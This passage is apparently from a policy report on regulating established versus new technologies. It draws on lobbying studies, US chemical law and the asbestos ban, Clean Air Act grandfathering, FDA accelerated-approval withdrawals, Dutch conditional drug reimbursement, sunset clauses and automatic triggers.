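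Resources may matter less than expected because the two sides were usually well matched, with a large imbalance on only 19 of the 98 issues. Baumgartner and colleagues add that powerful groups have already shaped existing policy, so they often need only to defend it. Their example is student lending, in which US banks charged fees for loans that the federal government guaranteed. The banks protected this arrangement in Congress after Congress. Lawmakers ended new lending of this kind in 2010, so the banks' dependence on the revenue delayed the change but did not prevent it.

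When policy does change, it tends to change a lot. Near the end of Bill Clinton's presidency, the US Environmental Protection Agency cut the sulphur allowed in petrol by 90%, which threatened many small refineries with bankruptcy. The refiners lobbied hard and lost. Carmakers had sided with environmental groups because a new report showed that cleaner petrol would cut emissions more than redesigning engines would. Nobody made a serious attempt in Congress to repeal the rule, and the next administration extended it to diesel. The rule came when nearly every driver already depended on petrol, but it changed what was in the fuel without stopping anyone from buying it.

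### Why the advantage extends to having no rule

*Advocacy Behavior and Conflict Expansion in Policy Debates* (Hojnacki, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2008) defines the status quo, for legislation, as whatever policy existed before the session of Congress began. By that definition, the status quo for an unregulated technology is no regulation. Every issue in the sample involved some existing policy, so applying the results to a technology with no rules at all is an extrapolation. But the main advantages that defenders of the status quo had do not require an industry with large revenue or many users.

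One advantage is that defenders can often do very little. About 27% of the defending sides did not contact ordinary members of Congress or their staff, compared with 15% of the challenging sides. These figures probably understate the gap, because the study left out anyone who felt safe enough not to get involved.

Defenders also have an easier argument to make. About 45% of the defending sides used only negative arguments, such as warnings about a proposal's cost or unintended effects. Challengers usually also had to explain why their own policy would work. More than a third of the challenging sides complained of a lack of attention or support, compared with 17% of the defending sides.

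Advocates of an early limit face all these difficulties. They have to draw attention to a harm that few people have seen, while opponents can reply that the limit's consequences are uncertain. Even a weak industry might therefore defeat an early limit without much lobbying. If the limit passes, its opponents become the ones seeking change and face the same difficulties.

Acting before an industry can organise may also help less than it seems to. Baumgartner and colleagues found that challengers opposed by organised interests were not clearly less likely to succeed. This is only weak evidence that such opposition is harmless, because groups have the most reason to mobilise against proposals that look likely to pass.

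## New products against existing ones under the same law

The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 allows a closer comparison than lobbying records, which cover disputes that differ in almost everything, from the subject to the people involved. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) oversees most industrial chemicals under this one statute, and Congress sorted those chemicals by whether companies were already selling them.

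### Sixty-two thousand chemicals and five restrictions

A company that wants to make a new chemical must notify EPA at least 90 days in advance and hand over any test results it has. Unlike the maker of a new medicine, it does not have to run any tests. The roughly 62,000 chemicals already on sale when EPA began reviewing new ones in 1979 went onto a list called the Inventory without first being checked for hazards. EPA could restrict these chemicals too, but it had to find the evidence itself.

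The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted the results a quarter of a century later. According to GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2005), EPA had required testing for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 existing chemicals and had restricted only five chemicals or groups of chemicals. Companies had submitted 32,000 new chemicals for review, and more than 3,500 of those reviews led to some action to reduce risk. The two rates are

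$$\frac{3{,}500}{32{,}000} \approx 11\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{5}{62{,}000} \approx 0.008\%.$$

By this count, a new chemical was about 1,400 times as likely to face action as an existing one. GAO elsewhere mentions more than 40,000 submissions, which would lower the rate for new chemicals to about 9%.

The ratio is misleading because most of the actions on new chemicals were much milder than a ban. In over 1,600 cases, the company withdrew its notice, sometimes after learning that EPA planned controls. EPA officials told GAO that companies often gave up when the market for a chemical was uncertain and EPA wanted tests, so some of these chemicals might have failed anyway. For over 1,200 others, EPA ordered workplace protections, or toxicity tests once production reached a certain level. For about 570, EPA required companies to notify the agency before putting the chemical to a significant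 new use. EPA issued formal rules for only four new chemicals, after finding that they would pose an unreasonable risk. The rules prohibit adding nitrites to certain metalworking fluids, because the mixture forms a substance that causes cancer in laboratory animals.

The gap depends heavily on what counts as action:

| What counts as action | New chemicals | Existing chemicals | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
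| Any action on new chemicals; only restrictions on existing ones | 11% | 0.008% | 1,400 |
| The same, but also counting required tests of existing chemicals | 11% | 0.3% | 33 |
| The same, but leaving out withdrawn notices | 6% | 0.3% | 18 |
| Only formal rules based on an unreasonable risk | 0.013% | 0.008% | 1.6 |

EPA hardly ever issued a formal rule for either new or existing chemicals. It seldom needed one for a new chemical, since it could issue an order or the company might withdraw. Most of the gap between the two groups therefore comes from the tools EPA had before a chemical went on sale, which took less effort than a rule.

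The count for existing chemicals is also too low in some respects. GAO's *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1994) explains that EPA generally preferred to deal with chemical risks under other laws, such as the Clean Air Act, so the figures omit limits on some existing chemicals. Many of the 62,000 were no longer sold by the 1990s. But one of the five restrictions covered polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), which Congress had singled out in the Act, so EPA initiated at most four.

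Greater knowledge of old chemicals does not explain well why regulators treat them more gently than new ones. In 1998, EPA looked for public data on 2,863 chemicals that companies made or imported in large amounts. It found results for all six basic measures of toxicity and environmental fate for only 7% of them, and no results for 43%. By 2005, it had reviewed the risks of only about 2% of the chemicals that were on the market in 1979.

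EPA didn't know much about new chemicals either. Only about 15% of notices included any health or safety test data, so EPA mostly predicted a chemical's toxicity from that of similar molecules. It made these predictions deliberately cautious, so some of the chemicals it restricted were probably harmless. Other chemicals may have passed too easily, because companies could usually increase production or find new uses after the review without telling EPA.

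### Is the legal standard part of the effect?

EPA's *New Chemicals and Existing Chemicals* gives the agency's explanation for what some people called its "new chemical bias". EPA could restrict a new chemical if the chemical "may present" an unreasonable risk, and could rely on data about similar chemicals. To restrict an existing chemical, it had to show that the chemical "will present" such a risk, which required conclusive data on that chemical. EPA admitted that it might control a new chemical while leaving a similar existing one, of equal or greater toxicity, uncontrolled.

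Other requirements made existing chemicals even harder to regulate than new ones. EPA had to choose the least burdensome restriction that would give adequate protection, and support it with enough evidence to withstand a court challenge. Its officials told GAO that the costs of a restriction were usually easier to document than the benefits. Before EPA could require tests of an existing chemical's risks, it had to show that the chemical might be risky, or that people or the environment might be substantially exposed to it. Making a rule to require tests could take two to ten years.

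Dependence may have contributed to the gap even if the legal standard explains it, since Congress may have written that standard because the country already depended on the chemicals. If so, the standard is one way dependence protects a product, and an analyst who adjusted for it would remove part of the effect under study. The standard is a confounder only if Congress had other reasons for it.

There is evidence for both views. Before restricting an existing chemical, EPA had to consider its benefits, the availability of substitutes, and the consequences for the national economy and small businesses. These factors come close to measuring society's dependence on the chemical. Existing chemicals also had manufacturers, workers and customers who could speak to Congress in 1976, which chemicals not yet invented did not have.

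Congress also had practical reasons to treat new and existing chemicals differently. EPA could not review 62,000 existing chemicals at once, but only several hundred new ones arrived each year. Nobody could have had conclusive data on a chemical that no one had yet made or used, so requiring such data would have made reviewing new chemicals pointless.

Every chemical on the Inventory got the stronger protection, including those that companies had stopped making. EPA estimated that only about 15,000 of some 70,000 listed chemicals were still in commerce. If Congress had cared only about dependence, it could have limited the protection to chemicals that people relied on. Dependence on chemicals in general probably helped to shape the law, but a chemical's date of entry decided which standard applied to it.

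The many withdrawals are better evidence about how firms behave. A company that has not yet built a plant or found customers may drop a chemical rather than pay hundreds of thousands of dollars for tests. One that already has an established product has much more to protect, as Coate and Morris's theory predicts.

### Asbestos

EPA chose asbestos as the test case for restricting an existing chemical. Builders and manufacturers had used the mineral fibre for decades in products such as insulation, and by the 1960s scientists widely agreed that it caused cancer. EPA announced in 1979 that it was considering a rule, but did not issue one until 1989.

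Rothschild (2023) used internal EPA records in *Unreasonable Risk* to find out why this took so long. From 1981 to 1983, officials appointed by President Reagan tried to negotiate a voluntary phase-out with the industry. In 1984, EPA had two draft rules ready, but the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that reviews regulations, blocked them for nearly two years. The asbestos manufacturers' trade association had lobbied the office privately, as had the Canadian embassy, because the province of Quebec owned a large stake in asbestos companies. The office stopped blocking the rules only after Congress investigated. EPA then spent almost three more years on hearings, public comments and revisions. Together, these delays took up nearly seven of the ten years.

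EPA's final rule, *Asbestos* (1989), banned the manufacture, import, processing and sale of almost all asbestos products in stages. Manufacturers sued, and the governments of Canada and Quebec took part in the case. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1991). EPA had compared a ban only with leaving asbestos unregulated, so it could not show that milder limits would fail. The court also criticised EPA for leaving many health benefits out of its figures, and thought a ban was especially hard to justify for products with no substitute.

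A month later, the court clarified that the ban still applied to products that nobody was making or importing when EPA issued the rule. The ban on new uses of asbestos also survived. With the same substance, agency and court, the limits survived where nobody depended on the product. But manufacturers also had the least reason to fight these limits.

Rothschild argues that EPA could have won the case. The agency ignored risks to the general population, left out known illnesses and assumed that protective equipment would keep workers safe. EPA officials then refused to put a monetary value on the deaths they did count, although the standard methods of the time would have shown that the benefits exceeded the costs. If Rothschild is right, the industry's influence is a better explanation for the delay than for the defeat. Still, EPA would not have needed such an analysis to temporarily restrict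 a new chemical.

EPA did not reissue the ban, and it did not try to ban any other existing chemical under the same section for the next 25 years, until Congress amended the Act. American use of asbestos fell anyway, from about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 to a few hundred tonnes a year by the early 2020s, as lawsuits, workplace rules and substitutes drove it out of most products.

Congress strengthened the Act in 2016, partly because the chemical industry wanted a new law. By the 2010s, states had passed more than 1,100 laws on harmful chemicals. Manufacturers could not easily make different products for different states, so they preferred a single federal standard. Under the amendments, EPA may no longer consider costs when deciding whether a risk is unreasonable, although it must still weigh them when choosing a restriction. It also no longer has to show that the restriction is the least burdensome.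 In return, if EPA finds that a use of a chemical poses no unreasonable risk, states generally can't restrict that use. Firms' dependence on a national market therefore helped produce a stronger federal law, which we would not expect from the usual claim about timing.

EPA used the new powers in 2024 to ban the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that companies still imported. *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026) lists these uses as gaskets, some vehicle brakes, brake blocks on oilfield equipment, and diaphragms for making chlorine. The phase-outs run from months to years, and the rule does not cover asbestos already in buildings. In 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would review the ban, but three weeks later it decided to keep it (E&E News, *EPA upholds Biden-era asbestos ban*).

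The ban then went before the court that had overturned the earlier ban. According to the Asbestos Disease Awareness Organization, or ADAO (2026), which had sued for a stricter rule, a government lawyer told the judges in 2026 that if EPA could not ban asbestos, it was unclear when it could ever ban a chemical. On 19 November that year, the court dismissed every challenge in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*. Engelhardt (2026) wrote for the court that no challenger had shown a right to sue. The industry associations had barely addressed whether they had that right, and the one chemical company in the case had withdrawn in May.

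The ban therefore stands, but the court never considered whether EPA had justified it. Two months earlier, the same court had struck down EPA's 2024 rule on methylene chloride, a solvent used in products such as paint strippers. *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that the judges found errors of law and too little evidence. During the first Trump administration, EPA had concluded that 47 of the 53 uses it examined posed an unreasonable risk. Restricting an existing chemical evidently remains difficult under the amended law.

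Few firms still depended on asbestos by 2024, so the final ban was only partly a late constraint under the definition based on dependence. This weakens the common use of asbestos as evidence that late constraints eventually succeed. The 1989 attempt is a better test because dependence was greater then, and most of that ban failed.

### Why legislators exempt existing plants

The US Clean Air Act draws a similar line between old and new factories and power stations. From 1970, it required new plants to meet federal emission standards. In 1977, Congress added New Source Review, which requires companies to get a permit before building a large new source of pollution, and usually to install modern pollution controls. Existing plants were exempt from both requirements until their owners modified them in a way that increased pollution. The European Union's AI Act also exempts many high-risk systems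 already on the market, unless their design changes significantly.

The economist Robert Stavins discusses the reasons for such exemptions in *Vintage-Differentiated Regulation* (2006). His title refers to rules whose strictness depends on when a plant or product entered service. One reason is that pollution controls usually cost less to design into a new plant than to add to an old one. Another is fairness to owners who invested under the earlier rules. The political reasons are harder to defend. Existing firms can lobby for an exemption, and strict standards for new plants also protect them from competition. Legislators know which companies and workers a rule for existing plants would hurt, while most of the people who would build or work in future plants do not yet know that a rule for new plants would affect them.

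Grandfathering does not prove that an industry has captured the legislature, because fitting expensive equipment to a plant that will close in two years may be wasteful. But this argument supports an exemption based on a plant's remaining life and the cost of the equipment, and the Clean Air Act's exemption had no expiry date.

An exemption may also be necessary to pass any rule at all. If existing firms would have blocked a law that applied to everyone, the choice was between a partial rule and none. The partial rule would appear as a success in a record of which laws passed. Dependence would have made the rule less strict without changing its chance of passing.

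### How strict rules for newcomers keep old plants running

A rule that covers only new plants can keep old ones running longer. Suppose an old power station costs \$40 per unit of electricity to run and maintain, and this cost rises by \$1 a year as the station ages. A new station would cost \$45 per unit, including construction. The owner will replace the old station after five years, when the costs are equal.

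Now suppose that a rule requires pollution controls costing \$10 per unit, but only on new stations. A new station then costs \$55, so the owner keeps the old one for 15 years. In general, if the controls cost $c$ per unit and the old station's cost rises by $g$ a year, the rule delays replacement by

$$\frac{c}{g} = \frac{10}{1} = 10 \text{ years}.$$

The delay can increase pollution. Say that the old station emits 10 kilograms of sulphur dioxide per unit of electricity, a new one without controls emits 6, and a new one with controls emits 1. If the owner produces one unit a year, total emissions are:

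| Years since the rule began | No rule | Rule for new stations only | Rule for all stations |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 50 | 50 | 5 |
| 15 | 110 | 150 | 15 |
| 23 | 158 | 158 | 23 |
| 30 | 200 | 165 | 30 |

The last column assumes that retrofitting the old station would cost more than \$15 per unit, so the owner replaces it immediately. From year 5 to year 23, total emissions are higher with a rule for new stations only than with no rule, although every new station is much cleaner. A stricter rule would make this worse at first. If the controls cost \$20 per unit, the owner would keep the old station for 25 years.

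In this example, the rule constrains new stations before they are built but deepens dependence on existing ones. It also gives the owners of old, exempt stations a reason to defend it, because their stations become more valuable with each year that newcomers face strict standards. The rule may therefore last because it benefits these owners, whether or not it serves the public.

In *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler*, Sylwia Bialek, Jack Gregory and Richard Revesz collected records of which coal boilers at power stations were exempt from the sulphur dioxide requirements for new sources. They estimated that the exemption led owners to run boilers more and retire them later, which increased emissions. A simple comparison of exempt and non-exempt boilers would tend to hide this effect, because exempt boilers are also older, and older boilers would normally run less and close sooner.

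The evidence on total pollution is less consistent. In a 1993 study of American electric utilities from 1969 to 1983, Randy Nelson, Tom Tietenberg and Michael Donihue found that stricter rules for new plants had left utilities with older equipment, but they found no clear evidence that this had increased emissions. The first years of a rule may also be too early to judge its effect, since many existing plants would have stayed open then anyway.

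The exemption also gave owners a reason to avoid useful improvements or to describe them as routine maintenance. Replacing worn-out parts could extend a plant's life by decades, but a large enough project might count as a modification and bring the plant under the rules for new sources. In 1999, the US government sued several utilities, alleging that they had rebuilt old coal plants without the required permits. The disputes continue. In July 2026, a federal appeals court rejected environmental groups' challenge to EPA's method for deciding when a change to an existing plant triggers a new review, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs EPA's Pollution Review Regulation Process*.

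The chemicals law could have a similar effect. A company that invents a safer substitute has to submit it to EPA and may have to pay for tests, while the more toxic chemical it would replace stays on sale. EPA was worried enough about this to negotiate agreements under which companies would extend the protections required for a new chemical to similar existing ones.

In 1990, when the country still got about half its electricity from coal, Congress restricted old power stations by capping the total sulphur dioxide that power stations could emit. It gave their owners tradable permits, mostly free and based on how much fuel each station had burned in the past. Emissions fell sharply. The free permits were also a form of grandfathering, because past polluters got something valuable that newcomers had to buy. But owners kept receiving permits after they closed a station and could sell them, so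 they did not have to keep an old boiler running to benefit.

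## Permission granted on condition that it can be withdrawn

Because it is hard to restrict an established product or judge a new one, policymakers often allow a product now and keep the power to remove it if evidence of harm or failure appears. In the economic models, this preserves the value of flexibility as long as the regulator can use that power in practice. Medicines provide the best record of whether regulators can, because health authorities have been approving drugs on these terms for decades.

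### Accelerated approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally approves a drug after trials show that it helps patients feel better, function better or live longer. During the AIDS crisis, such trials kept promising drugs from dying patients. Since 1992, the FDA has granted "accelerated approval" to drugs for serious conditions based on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumour shrinkage that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if the trial fails or never happens. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) reports that Merck credits the programme with bringing its cancer drug Keytruda to patients about three years sooner.

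Three recent counts agree fairly well on what happened next. *Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals* (Ronnebaum) excludes vaccines, blood products, and gene and cell therapies. *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval* (Friends of Cancer Research) covers all kinds of medicine. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (Tibau, Cliff and colleagues, 2025) covers only cancer drugs. All three count each use of a drug separately.

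| Count | Approvals granted | Confirmed | Withdrawn | Pending |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ronnebaum | 1992–2025 | 60% | 14% | 26% |
| Friends of Cancer Research | 1992–2024 | 55% | 13% | 32% |
| Tibau and colleagues | 1992–2022 | 61% | 19% | 20% |

The median cancer approval that ended in withdrawal lasted 3.8 years. Withdrawals took longer in some other fields of medicine.

Drugs do get withdrawn, but these percentages don't show how many should have been. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* found that 18 of 67 US cancer drugs still awaiting confirmation had passed their deadline. Some drugs also gain full approval without being shown to improve survival or quality of life. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite a study that found this for a third of the fully approved cancer drugs that FDA had first approved because they delayed tumour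 growth.

Companies rarely fight a withdrawal. They requested it themselves in 92% of Ronnebaum's cases, often after FDA had asked them to, and have formally contested only three. One reason may be that they had few sales left to protect. *Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval* (Craven, 2025) describes research on drugs that lost approval for one use but stayed on sale for another. Doctors could still prescribe them for the withdrawn use, but those prescriptions fell once the confirmatory trial had failed, so dependence on the drugs for that use had already declined before the regulator acted.

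Much also depends on whether the regulator tries to withdraw permission. From the start, FDA had the power to withdraw approvals, but 24 of the 31 withdrawals of cancer drug approvals that Tibau and colleagues counted came in the five years before August 2024. The pace then dropped again. FDA's removal of one use of the cancer drug Xpovio in April 2026 was the first such withdrawal since 2024, according to BioCentury's *FDA's April approvals include slimmer label for Xpovio, two NMEs* (2026).

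### Midodrine and Makena

Midodrine treats orthostatic hypotension, a fall in blood pressure on standing up that can make people faint. FDA gave it accelerated approval in September 1996, and by August 2008 was threatening to withdraw that approval (FDA Law Blog, 2008, *FDA Issues Comments Concerning Midodrine HCl Exclusivity Issues*). On 16 August 2010, almost 14 years after the approval, FDA formally proposed withdrawal because the companies had not completed the required studies (Karst, 2010, *FDA Issues NOOH Proposing to Withdraw All Midodrine HCl Approvals*). FDA had never before taken this step against a drug with accelerated approval.

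Within about three weeks, by 8 September, FDA had decided to keep midodrine's approval for the time being. It had told patients to keep taking the drug and was planning a special programme to supply them, according to I.M. Matters' *Hypotension drug faces withdrawal* (2010). In a letter dated 8 September, ASN (2010), a society of kidney specialists, and other physicians' groups thanked FDA for considering how withdrawal would affect patients. Doctors were still prescribing generic midodrine in the 2020s.

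Patients and doctors depended on the drug, and this seems to have been enough to cause the retreat. The original manufacturer's revenue does not explain it. BioCentury's *ProAmatine midodrine hydrocholride regulatory update* (2010) reports that Shire, which sold the original brand, had told FDA the previous November that it planned to stop selling the drug. Shire had run trials, but FDA considered them inconclusive and wanted more. Other companies sold cheap generic versions and presumably had little reason to pay for an expensive trial that would benefit all their competitors. The case fits Wansley's prediction well, since he predicted that users could defeat a restriction without a powerful firm's help.

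Makena was a weekly injection to reduce the risk of premature birth in women who had already had one. FDA approved it in 2011 and required a trial to confirm its benefit, but the trial did not do so. FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal in 2020, but the hearing requested by the manufacturer, Covis, did not take place until October 2022. Contemporary Pediatrics' *FDA officially withdraws approval of Makena* notes that Covis announced a voluntary withdrawal in March 2023. The approval of Makena and eight generic versions ended on 6 April 2023, according to FDA's legal notice (2023). Companies were therefore free to sell the drug for 30 months after FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing it.

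Makena had no approved substitute either, as Covis pointed out in BioPharma Boardroom's *Covis Statement on FDA Decision to Withdraw Approval of Makena®* (2023). FDA's commissioner withdrew the drug anyway, though he called it tragic that researchers had found no effective treatment (Craven, *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena*, 2023). The clearest difference from midodrine is that a completed trial of Makena had failed, whereas midodrine's trials were missing or inconclusive. The way patients use the drugs may also have mattered. People who take midodrine for years may notice if they feel faint without it, but a woman who takes Makena during one pregnancy cannot tell whether it made any difference.

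### What the 2022 reform changed

Congress revised accelerated approval in late 2022. FDA can now require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before approval, and companies must report progress every 180 days instead of once a year. Congress also set out a procedure for withdrawing approval. The earlier law guaranteed the company a hearing but defined little else (Troutman Pepper, 2024). Now FDA must explain the proposed withdrawal, offer a meeting, consider a written appeal and public comments, and consult an advisory committee if the company asks for one. AgencyIQ's *Accelerated Removal* points out that the law calls this procedure "expedited" but sets no deadlines for the steps.

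FDA first used the procedure on Pepaxto, a drug for multiple myeloma. It approved the drug in February 2021 and issued the final withdrawal on 23 February 2024 (Tobolowsky and Butler, 2024, *FDA Flexes its New FDORA Muscles in Withdrawing an Accelerated Approval*). The dispute took seven months, compared with 30 for Makena. But Pepaxto's manufacturer was no longer selling it in the United States, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA issues final decision to withdraw approval of Pepaxto*, so hardly anyone depended on it. FDA has not yet used the procedure on a drug that a company is selling to many patients.

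The rule about trials probably matters more. Once patients can get a drug from their own doctor, fewer will join a trial in which they might receive a placebo. Approval therefore makes it harder to collect the evidence on which withdrawal depends. Among the cancer uses that the FDA eventually withdrew, the median time to withdrawal was 3.8 years if a trial was already running at approval and 7.3 years if not. This comparison covers only 31 withdrawals, and companies that start trials promptly may differ in other ways.

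The FDA can still make exceptions. In September 2025, it approved Forzinity for Barth syndrome, a genetic disorder with fewer than 150 living US patients. The company had planned to pay for its confirmatory trial by selling a voucher it would receive on approval, and did not have to start enrolling patients until early 2026.

The reform also did not remove the pressure to keep a drug available. Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease. In its confirmatory trial, treated children improved by 2.6 points on a 34-point scale of movement and untreated children by 1.9, a gap that could easily be due to chance. FDA nevertheless gave it full approval for patients who could walk and accelerated approval for those who could not. After several patients died of liver failure, FDA demanded in 2025 that the company stop shipping it. Patients and parents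 campaigned against this, and FDA soon let treatment resume for those who could walk. Patients receive Elevidys only once, so many of the campaigners were presumably families still hoping to get it, which suggests that people can come to depend on the prospect of a treatment as well as on the treatment itself.

### Conditional reimbursement in the Netherlands

The Dutch government applied the same idea to paying for drugs. From 2006 to 2012, it let expensive hospital medicines into the basic insurance package for four years while researchers studied how well the drugs worked in practice and whether they were worth the price. CVZ, the council that advised the health minister on insurance, would then reassess each drug.

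The scheme's first serious test concerned drugs for Pompe and Fabry disease, two rare inherited disorders in which the body lacks an enzyme. In draft advice leaked to the press in the summer of 2012, CVZ proposed to stop paying for the Fabry drugs altogether and for the Pompe drug except in the classic form of the disease, which affects babies. It accepted that the drugs had some effect, but they cost between €200,000 and €700,000 per patient per year. Patients had no alternative treatment and could not pay such sums themselves.

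The leak caused a public outcry. The health minister, Edith Schippers, said on the radio that expensive medicines would stay in the package if they really helped patients (DutchNews' *Expensive medicines will be paid for, says minister* (2012)). Even the insurers' association wanted the payments to continue, though its members stood to save money if they stopped (DutchNews' *Healthcare insurers unhappy with expensive medicines advice* (2012)).

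In November 2012, Schippers defended the principle of the scheme in a letter to parliament, *Geneesmiddelenbeleid* (Dutch Ministry of Health, 2012). She wrote that if no drug ever left the package, conditional admission would in practice be permanent, which she called untenable. Two days later, CVZ reversed itself and advised her to keep paying for all the patients, subject to conditions. *Health insurance council to put patients first* (DutchNews, 2013) reports that its chairman said the following August that CVZ would in future consider how stopping payment would affect patients.

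Schippers settled the matter in October 2013 with price agreements, which she described in another letter, *Geneesmiddelenbeleid* (Dutch Ministry of Health, 2013). The treatments cost about €60 million a year for roughly 184 patients, or some €326,000 each. The manufacturers agreed to substantial reductions on condition that the prices stay secret, so outsiders cannot check how much the threat of withdrawal lowered them. Schippers concluded that the government should, if possible, negotiate prices before admitting a drug. CVZ's successor, the National Health Care Institute, later followed this approach with a newer Pompe drug in *Package advice avalglucosidase alfa (Nexviadyme)* (2024), which recommends covering it only after price negotiations.

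Evaluations found that the scheme hardly ever removed anything. *Governance of conditional reimbursement practices in the Netherlands* (Boon, Martins and Koopmanschap, 2014) examined the scheme's 14 drugs for rare diseases. CVZ had finished reassessing only four, on average 563 days late. It gave negative advice on three, and all three stayed in the package. Boon and colleagues report that the cost data were still crude after four years and that patient groups had prepared media campaigns in advance. People had also come to see the drugs as an "acquired right".

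Makady, van Veelen and colleagues later evaluated the whole scheme in *Implementing managed entry agreements in practice* (2019). Only 12 of the 49 selected drugs had completed the procedure, 11 of them late. For five of the 12, the research did not show whether doctors were using the drug appropriately or whether it was worth its cost. The advisers recommended ending payment for two drugs, but neither recommendation had taken effect.

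An experiment suggests that bad data and good campaigning do not fully explain this. Lawerman-van de Wetering, van Exel and Brouwer (2017), in *The Challenge of Conditional Reimbursement*, asked 1,169 members of the Dutch public and 90 policymakers to choose between hypothetical treatments. Both groups favoured a treatment that insurance already covered over an otherwise identical one that it did not. This is close to a direct test of status quo bias in the people who make such decisions, though the choices had no real consequences.

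But keeping the Pompe and Fabry drugs may have been the right decision. They helped patients, and how much a country should pay for that is partly a moral question. The reassessments also led to narrower rules about who should start and stop treatment. For the asthma drug Xolair, the manufacturer agreed to bear the cost whenever a patient did not benefit. So even when the government was unwilling to remove a drug that people had come to depend on, it could still change the drug's price and conditions of use.

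A stricter scheme replaced the old one in 2019. Versteeg, Stam and colleagues explain in *Coverage With Evidence Development For Medicines with Insufficient Evidence Of Clinical Benefit* that the manufacturer, doctors and patient organisation must all sign an exit plan before payment begins. Insurance then covers only patients who take part in the research. Nobody knows yet whether the exit plans will work, because no drug had completed the regular programme and its final reassessment by April 2025. Few companies seem keen to join. The government expected two drugs a year but had only six participants or candidates after about six years, and the makers of four suitable drugs declined invitations to apply.

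### What made withdrawal possible

| Drug | Approved alternative? | Evidence at the time | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avastin for breast cancer | Yes | Four trials showed no benefit | FDA withdrew this use in 2011, after 11 months |
| Midodrine | No | Trials inconclusive | FDA retreated in about three weeks |
| Makena | No | Trial showed no benefit | FDA withdrew it in 2023, after 30 months |
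| Pepaxto | Yes | Failed to show safety or efficacy | FDA withdrew it in 2024, after seven months |
| Pompe and Fabry drugs | No | Some benefit, at a very high price | The Dutch government kept paying, at a lower price |

Five cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that substitutes make withdrawal easier and faster but aren't strictly necessary. Makena was withdrawn without one, though its dispute took by far the longest. In every successful withdrawal, the regulator had clear evidence that the drug had failed. Doubt about whether a drug worked or was worth the money was not enough.

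The burden of proof also mattered. With asbestos, it lay on EPA. With Makena, the company had to show that the drug worked, so FDA could withdraw it without showing that it had hurt anyone. This may partly explain why FDA has withdrawn about one accelerated approval in seven, while EPA restricted almost no existing chemicals. The two groups are hardly comparable, though, because FDA grants accelerated approval where the evidence is limited.

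Even so, an accelerated approval has no end date. If the evidence never arrives, the drug stays on sale until FDA acts. FDA approved Exondys 51 for Duchenne muscular dystrophy in 2016, against the judgment of some of its own staff. The company missed its deadline for confirming that the drug works and was still selling it ten years after approval. European conditional licences, by contrast, lapse after one year unless the authorities renew them, so the authorities have to make a decision. The European Union's medicines committee first gave a negative opinion on ataluren, another Duchenne drug, in September 2023. The European Commission did not end the licence until March 2025, after three more negative opinions. The Dutch programme stopped admitting new patients after the first opinion and ended treatment for existing patients in April 2025.

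Medicines are an imperfect guide to other technologies. Patients with no alternative treatment are extremely dependent on a drug, and few people would defend an app as fiercely as parents defend their child's medicine. Regulators might therefore find it easier to withdraw an ordinary product. In other ways drugs are easier to withdraw, because they have an identifiable seller, need a licence from the outset and seldom have other systems built on them. A hospital, for example, can stop prescribing one drug much more easily than it can replace the software that runs its wards.

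### Rules that end by themselves

A sunset clause ends a law or a permission on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. In principle, this solves the problem of falling attention that Freitas-Groff identified, because it forces a decision even when hardly anyone is interested. But the people who benefit from the policy are likely to be interested, and they can prepare for the decision because they know when it will come.

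Texas's record comes closest to showing how often sunset clauses work. Since 1977, most of its state agencies have had to close on a set date unless the legislature continues them. The legislature has abolished roughly 40 outright and kept the large majority of those it reviewed. Congress also tended to renew in the best-known federal cases. In 1981 it created a tax credit for companies' research that was meant to expire after a few years. It extended the credit more than a dozen times and made it permanent in 2015. The Patriot Act of 2001 gave 16 surveillance powers an end date, and Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006. It kept renewing the other two until they lapsed in 2020, when the House and Senate could not agree on terms. These federal cases are not typical, so they don't show how often sunset clauses work.

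An end date means that those who want to keep a rule must win a new vote, whether the rule permits a technology or restricts it. In 1994, Congress banned the manufacture and sale of many semi-automatic rifles to civilians for ten years. The ban lapsed in 2004 without a repeal vote, and an attempt to restore it failed in the Senate in 2013. Americans have since bought millions of these rifles. Legislators sometimes add a sunset clause to win votes for an early restriction, but by the time it expires, the industry may be strong enough to block its renewal.

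### Triggers agreed in advance

A trigger starts a rule when a specified event occurs. It needs a measurable threshold, someone required to check whether it has been met, and a consequence that follows without another vote. Once the threshold is met, the restriction takes effect even if the legislature does nothing further, whereas a promise to reconsider leaves the technology unrestricted unless the legislature acts.

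Let $r$ be the chance that supporters of a restriction could get it through the legislature after the event, and $v$ the chance that opponents could pass a law to stop it. Then

$$\text{chance of restriction} = \begin{cases} r & \text{with a promise to reconsider} \\ 1 - v & \text{with a trigger.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose $r$ and $v$ were both 32%, the success rate of well-resourced challengers in the lobbying study by Baumgartner and his colleagues. The restriction would then take effect 32% of the time with a promise and 68% of the time with a trigger. These numbers are illustrative, and $v$ could be far higher if many people depend on what the trigger would take away.

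In 1997, the US Congress adopted a formula that would automatically cut doctors' fees under Medicare, the health insurance programme for older people, if spending grew faster than a target. It cut fees by about 5% in 2002. From 2003, whenever another cut was due, doctors warned that they might stop seeing Medicare patients. Congress passed 17 laws to postpone the cuts before abolishing the formula in 2015. The trigger had a clear threshold and an automatic consequence, but Congress could suspend it, and the voters most affected were numerous and elderly.

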